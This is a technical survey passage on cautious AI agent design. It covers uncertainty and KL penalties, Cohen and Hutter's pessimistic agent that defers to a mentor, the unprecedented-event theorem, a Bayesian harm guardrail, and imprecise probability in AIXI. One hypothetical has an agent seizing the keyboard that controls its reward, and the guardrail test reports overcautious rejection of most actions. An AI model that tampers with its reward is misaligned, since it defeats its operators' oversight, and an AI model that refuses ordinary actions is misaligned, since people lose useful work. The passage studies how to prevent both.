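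*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty still gives bad outputs some probability if the base policy does, and that reducing this probability further must lower the average return. Its method, RePULSe, aims for a better trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives novelty itself a negative value, arguing that it is a warning sign of dangerous environments and of conflict with what people want.

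### Familiar harm and unfamiliar situations

An uncertainty penalty, like a reward for accurate prediction, gives the delivery robot no reason to avoid breaking a vase if it already confidently predicts the breakage. A KL penalty would even discourage the robot from taking a longer route around the vase if its base policy has always taken the short one. A reward ensemble would help only if some of its members had learned that people care about the vase. Lowering the reward for broken vases would solve the problem, but someone must first identify the harm.

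Penalising uncertainty discourages useful rare actions as well as dangerous ones. A new and better treatment, or an honest answer that few people have written down, is therefore at a disadvantage. Adding an exploration bonus does not always fix this. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) shows that in one common design, the bonus changes the reward model, but training under a KL penalty still does not lead the language model towards answers its base policy rarely gives.

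All these penalties work by comparison, so they help only when the agent has a safer option. Suppose the delivery robot's building catches fire, and its data contains nothing similar. Driving on, stopping and turning back might incur penalties of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. These differences are too small to guide the robot, and increasing λ would only magnify any errors in them. A halt state doesn't help either, since every action leads there. The robot needs another option whose consequences it knows, such as calling a person.

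## Planning for the worst case and deferring to a mentor

When an agent can't use its own models to decide what to do, it may still be able to hand control to a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent built around this option. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that any of its more probable world-models predicts, rather than subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

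Cohen and Hutter start from the problem that designers cannot list every outcome an advanced AI should avoid. An agent in a small world could repeat what it had seen a trusted person do in the same state, but in a complex world the same state hardly ever recurs. If the world changes, an action that was safe last year may also be dangerous now.

### The pessimistic agent

The agent holds ordinary Bayesian beliefs, with a weight for each world-model. At each step it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy π that maximises

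min over ν in the chosen set of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in world-model ν from the present history onward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher β brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. The design adapts Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which takes a maximum over models where this one takes a minimum.

Suppose an agent has four world-models and must choose between a novel act and a familiar one:

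| World-model | Weight | Value of the novel act | Value of the familiar act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises expected value takes the novel act, which averages 0.78 against 0.49 for the familiar one. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent needs models A, B and C, whose weights add up to 0.98. The worst case is then 0 for the novel act and 0.4 for the familiar one, so it takes the familiar act. With β at 0.8, A and B are enough, so the worst case is 0.8 for the novel act and 0.5 for the familiar one, and the agent takes the novel act.

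The choice changes when β reaches 0.9, because the set then includes model C. C now counts as much as A, although A is more than seven times as probable. A designer can still work out which dangers the agent is sure to consider. The models left out of the set always have a combined weight below 1 − β, so if the models that predict a disaster have a combined weight of at least 1 − β, the set includes at least one of them.

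With the levers from the earlier examples, this agent pulls the coin lever, as does the agent that penalises model uncertainty. Every world-model values the coin lever at 0.5, because the agent averages over known randomness before it takes the minimum across models. The untried lever is worth 1 in one model and 0 in the other, so its worst case is 0. The pessimistic agent's utility function contains only reward, so its uncertainty affects its choices only when its models disagree about reward. A penalty on mutual information would also apply when the models disagree about something irrelevant to reward, such as the colour of a wall.

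### When the agent asks its mentor

Left alone, a pessimistic agent might never find out that model C is wrong. At any step, therefore, it can let a mentor choose the action. Like Mentee, it keeps a second set of probabilities, over the policies that the mentor might be following. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its posterior.
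2. It calculates X, the value of that policy in that world-model.
3. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. In the four-model case with β at 0.95, Y is 0.4. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel act. It draws model A with probability 0.60 and then defers if Z is below 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. It draws model B with probability 0.30 and then defers if Z is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. It never defers if it draws model C or D. The total probability of deferring is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.21, so the agent lets the mentor try the novel act about one time in five. If it were sure that the mentor would take the familiar act, it would defer only 4.5% of the time.

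Mentee asks for help when it expects to learn something, whereas the pessimistic agent asks when the mentor might earn more reward than it would, and learns as a by-product.

Cohen and Hutter prove the same two guarantees as for Mentee. The value of the agent's own policy at least approaches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The guarantees again require the priors to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They also require every reward the agent actually receives to be at least some small positive number.

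To see why the agent catches up, suppose the mentor's policy stayed clearly better than the agent's. The agent would then keep deferring with a probability that did not shrink toward zero, and would keep seeing the results of the mentor's policy. All the models in its set would come to predict those results correctly, so the worst-case value of the mentor's policy would approach its true value. The agent would then choose that policy or a better one, which contradicts the assumption.

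The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½, so the mentor averages ¾. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

Plaut and colleagues class the reward guarantee among those that don't count past errors against the agent, and Mentee's guarantee has the same weakness. They contrast the reward guarantee with a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, whose agent approaches the best possible reward even where errors are permanent, if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, while Cohen and Hutter's agent can have infinitely many world-models.

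There is also no limit on how long the requests take to become rare. If the agent asks with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, that probability goes to zero, but the expected number of requests grows without limit. More is known about the pessimistic imitator from the previous section, which asks for help where its hypotheses about a person disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of its request probabilities have a finite sum. If that sum is S, the probabilities over a million steps add up to at most 10,000 times the cube root of S.

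### Why the agent rarely sets a precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history, including the latest action, is in the set. For any event in a chosen class, a designer can set β so high that, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the event ever happens, the mentor and not the agent chose the action at which it first happened. The designer needs an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute, but not a definition of the event.

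The proof uses the same kind of world-model as the dogmatic prior, which kept AIXI following one policy by making it expect zero reward if it deviated. Let μ be the true environment and E an event that has not happened. Let μ_E be an environment that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

1. As with the dogmatic prior, the ratio between the weights of μ and μ_E stays fixed until E happens.
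2. The weight of the true environment is unlikely to fall far. The probability that it ever drops to 1/*c* of its starting value is at most 1/*c*. The reasoning is the same as for a share whose price has no expected growth. If it had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, people could profit on average by buying it and waiting.
3. The weight of μ_E therefore probably stays above some positive floor. If 1 − β is smaller than that floor, the agent's set must always include μ_E.
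4. With μ_E in the set, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst case of 0. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent defers.

The probability that the agent never causes E first is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the altered copy. The dogmatic prior controlled AIXI by giving the threat most of the weight. Here the threat can have a minute weight, because the agent ignores weights once it has formed its set.

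The proof works only if the model class contains both the true environment and its altered copy for each event. The four models in the table include no such copies, so the theorem would not apply to them. Cohen and Hutter satisfy the condition by letting the agent consider every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can check within matching limits. For example, if the agent considers every world-model that runs in polynomial time, the theorem covers every event checkable in polynomial time, because a model with the check added still runs in polynomial time.

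A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, provided that a program within the limits can recognise such actions. The agent also gains no reward by causing an unprecedented event or provoking its mentor into causing one, because μ_E gives no reward after the event, whoever caused it.

### Delayed harm, inaction and existing precedents

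The theorem depends on who chooses the action at the step when the event happens, but harm often comes later than the action that caused it. Suppose a robot lights a slow fuse, and after ten steps it sees that the building has burnt down. If the event is "the building has burnt down", it will now happen whatever the robot does. Every plan has a worst case of 0, so the robot defers. The mentor is then in charge when the event happens, and the theorem holds even though the robot lit the fuse. The altered copy did give the robot a reason not to light the fuse, since its reward would stop after ten steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot won't light it.

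Michael Cohen (2020), in a forum post with the same title as the paper, points to a different event, in which the agent takes an action that will eventually cause the fire with at least a certain probability. This event happens immediately, so the theorem can rule it out. But checking for it requires a forecast, which may be too hard to compute within the limits of the class.

Failing to act creates a similar problem. If the fire starts by itself, the altered copy for a burnt building gives the robot some reason to put it out. But suppose the robot would have to break a window to do so, and this has never happened before. The altered copy for broken windows gives that action a worst case of 0 at once, while driving on still brings ten steps of reward before the building is gone, so the worst-case rule favours driving on. The robot may still call its mentor, because the mentor could probably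 earn more, but with Z drawn from between 0 and 2, the chance of a call at any one step is below 50% as long as Y is positive. The robot would probably call within a few steps, but a designer would want it to call immediately.

The theorem gives no protection against harm that has a precedent. Once a vase has broken and the robot has continued to receive reward, its experience rules out the altered copy for broken vases. A second broken vase is also unprecedented, but its description is a little longer, so its altered copy may have less weight. For any fixed β, some events are too complex for the theorem to give useful protection against them. An agent that avoided every unprecedented event could do nothing, since every moment is new in some respect.

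The theorem also applies to good events. If the event "the agent cures a disease" is simple enough, a very pessimistic agent will leave the first cure to its mentor.

The mentor may also set the first precedent. Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, gives the example of a big red button that the agent will not press unless it has seen the mentor press it. If the mentor presses the button once during a drill, pressing it has a precedent, though pressing it outside a drill still does not. That event is more complicated, so the agent needs a higher β to be equally safe from it.

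A mentor can set a precedent without doing anything unusual. In the coin example, suppose an observer tries to judge from the actions whether the coin is fair. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would be unlikely ever to become 99% sure that the coin was biased. Because the agent favours heads, however, the observer becomes 99% sure with probability 1. Yet by the precedent theorem, a very pessimistic agent will probably not choose the action that finally convinces the observer. So the agent probably brings the observer close to 99%, and an ordinary coin toss by the mentor takes the observer the remaining distance.

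### How much pessimism is enough

By the formula for the bound, β may have to be very close to 1. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, adding the event takes 20 bits of program, and each bit halves a model's weight. The altered copy then has a weight of about 10⁻¹². To keep the agent's chance of setting the precedent below 1%, the designer needs 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹⁴.

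Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. This can recover at most a factor of a million. No evidence changes the ratio between the weights of the true environment and the altered copy before the event happens, so 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻⁸ even if the agent became nearly certain of the truth.

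An agent that considers such improbable models will find many that predict disaster from harmless acts. Cohen wrote in the post that it was unclear how useful the agent would be once people could be confident it was safe. It would need more observations before acting, and might never become much better than a human. Shah compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for large effects on the world. Shah was unsure whether any method that ignores human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah still thought people underrated the point that AI systems could avoid existential risk by not doing extreme, high-impact things in new situations.

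Cohen and Hutter reply informally to the worry about usefulness. They say that people very often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. An agent with β at 0.99 could exploit those patterns and so outperform its mentor. But the bound in the example above required a β much closer to 1, so this argument does not show that an agent with the full safety guarantee would be useful.

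They also argue that moderate pessimism could stop an agent from taking control of its own reward. Suppose two equally probable world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In the first, its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are. In the second, it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard is worth 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, while honest work is worth 0.4 in both. An expected-value maximiser seizes the keyboard, for an average of 0.5. The pessimistic agent works honestly, even with β at 0.5. Much less pessimism is enough here than in the theorem because the first model is probable. If the agent gave that model very little weight, β would have to be close to 1 again.

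*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests a related rule as a guardrail. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all more probable ones. For the four models in the table, these ratios are 1, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.02, so an α of 0.05 would keep A, B and C. If α is small enough, the true theory probably stays in the set forever, and the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm is then at least the true probability.

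In the test, an agent chose among ten levers for up to 25 steps, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent did not know which of 1,024 theories correctly linked each lever's features to its average reward. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, and neither was consistently better. The experiment confirms that the worst-case rule can prevent harm, but it does so mostly by rejecting actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit this overcaution.

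No computer could run the pessimistic agent with a rich class of world-models. Plaut and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the truth, or something close to it, and an environment simple enough for the agent to calculate its posterior. Cohen suggested approximating the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. He also warned that people might never find a practical approximation that preserved the safety results. The penalties used in practice rely on ensembles, which are a crude substitute because they don't come close to containing an altered copy of the world-model for every simple event.

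### Older proposals for choice under ambiguity

Economists had studied a similar caution in people long before. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability *p* of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because *p* would have to be below ½ when red wins and above ½ when black wins. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

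A set of probabilities can explain the preference for the first urn. If a person considers every *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 and follows the Γ-maximin rule, also called maxmin expected utility, either bet on the second urn is worth 0.3, while the first urn is worth 0.5. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes that the rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Pathak credit Isaac Levi with the name "credal set" for a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. They credit Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability built on such sets.

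Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent takes the minimum in the same way but gets its set differently. In maxmin expected utility, the set is the person's entire belief, and its members have no weights. The pessimistic agent has a single ordinary prior and derives a new set from it at every step, so a model can leave the set when evidence makes it improbable. The agent also replans at every step, and because the set may have changed, it can abandon a plan it preferred a moment earlier.

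Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped develop, combines worst-case choice with an update rule meant to keep plans consistent. The agent averages over ordinary uncertainty but assumes the worst under Knightian uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning probabilities. After an observation, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned if it had observed something else (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

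The earlier example of harmful information shows what this achieves. A worst-case agent gave up a bet worth 0.5 on a fair coin for a safe 0.4 after a light showed that the coin matched a second one with an unknown chance *u* of heads. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees a match also counts the bet it would have made if the coins had differed, which contributes (1 − *u*)/2. Its options then score

keep the bet: *u*/2 + (1 − *u*)/2 = 0.5

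take the safe payoff: 0.2 + (1 − *u*)/2

The 0.2 is the safe 0.4 times the ½ probability of a match. The second score falls to 0.2 when *u* is 1, so the agent keeps the bet and the light does no harm.

Aryal and colleagues implemented such an agent for small problems with a fixed state. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. The agent's actions could not change its state, so the experiment does not test how it would explore in a world with traps.

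An agent that plans for the worst case may still seek out the unfamiliar. In the problem that Kosoy and Pathak study, each hypothesis assigns every lever a set of possible distributions, and an adversary picks one of them before each pull. The learner tries to match the best worst-case payoff it could get if it knew the true hypothesis from the start. A simple version of their algorithm pulls any lever that its current guess cannot account for, to learn more about that lever. The learner assumes the worst about what the adversary will do, but is optimistic about what it has yet to learn. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead averages over the randomness within each world-model and assumes the worst about which model is true.

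When the rewards and constraints are linear and the sets of arms and outcomes are balls, Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in polynomial time and its regret over *T* steps grows roughly as √*T*. They also show that several small generalisations of this worst-case planning problem are NP-hard.

### Missing probability in universal agents

Imprecise probabilities also arise in AIXI, even though they were not added to make it cautious. World-models that stop producing output leave some probability unassigned, which is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what happens next. The incomplete model then represents a credal set containing every distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations.

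To evaluate a non-negative utility function *u* under such a model ν, they use the Choquet integral:

value = ∫ ν(*u* ≥ *b*) d*b*, for *b* from 0 upward

The Choquet integral counts the missing probability towards a utility level *b* only if every possible continuation reaches *b*. For bounded utilities, the integral equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows the maxmin rule. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is zero reward forever. The integral then equals AIXI's standard value function, and treating the missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same value.

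The two interpretations can also favour opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always taking the first action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the second is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the first. If it means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it. Assuming the worst can therefore make an agent bolder if its list of possible outcomes leaves out a worse one, such as death.

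This kind of pessimism applies only to probability that the models leave unassigned. AIXI still averages over models that disagree. With the four models in the table, it would choose the novel act, with a value of 0.78 against 0.49 for the alternative, even if models C and D stopped making predictions after that act. It therefore lacks the aversion to unprecedented events that Cohen and Hutter designed into their agent.

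Wyeth and Hutter found an unexpected mathematical advantage in treating the missing probability as ignorance. If a program can approximate the agent's beliefs and utility function from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Approximating the agent's value from below can fail when the missing probability is instead treated as death and some rewards are negative. They caution that viewing the beliefs as imprecise does not in itself justify assuming the worst. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum summary of the paper, Wyeth calls the result one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance. Wyeth adds that any application to safety would come much later, and does not expect a safe and useful utility function for AIXI to be easy to write down.
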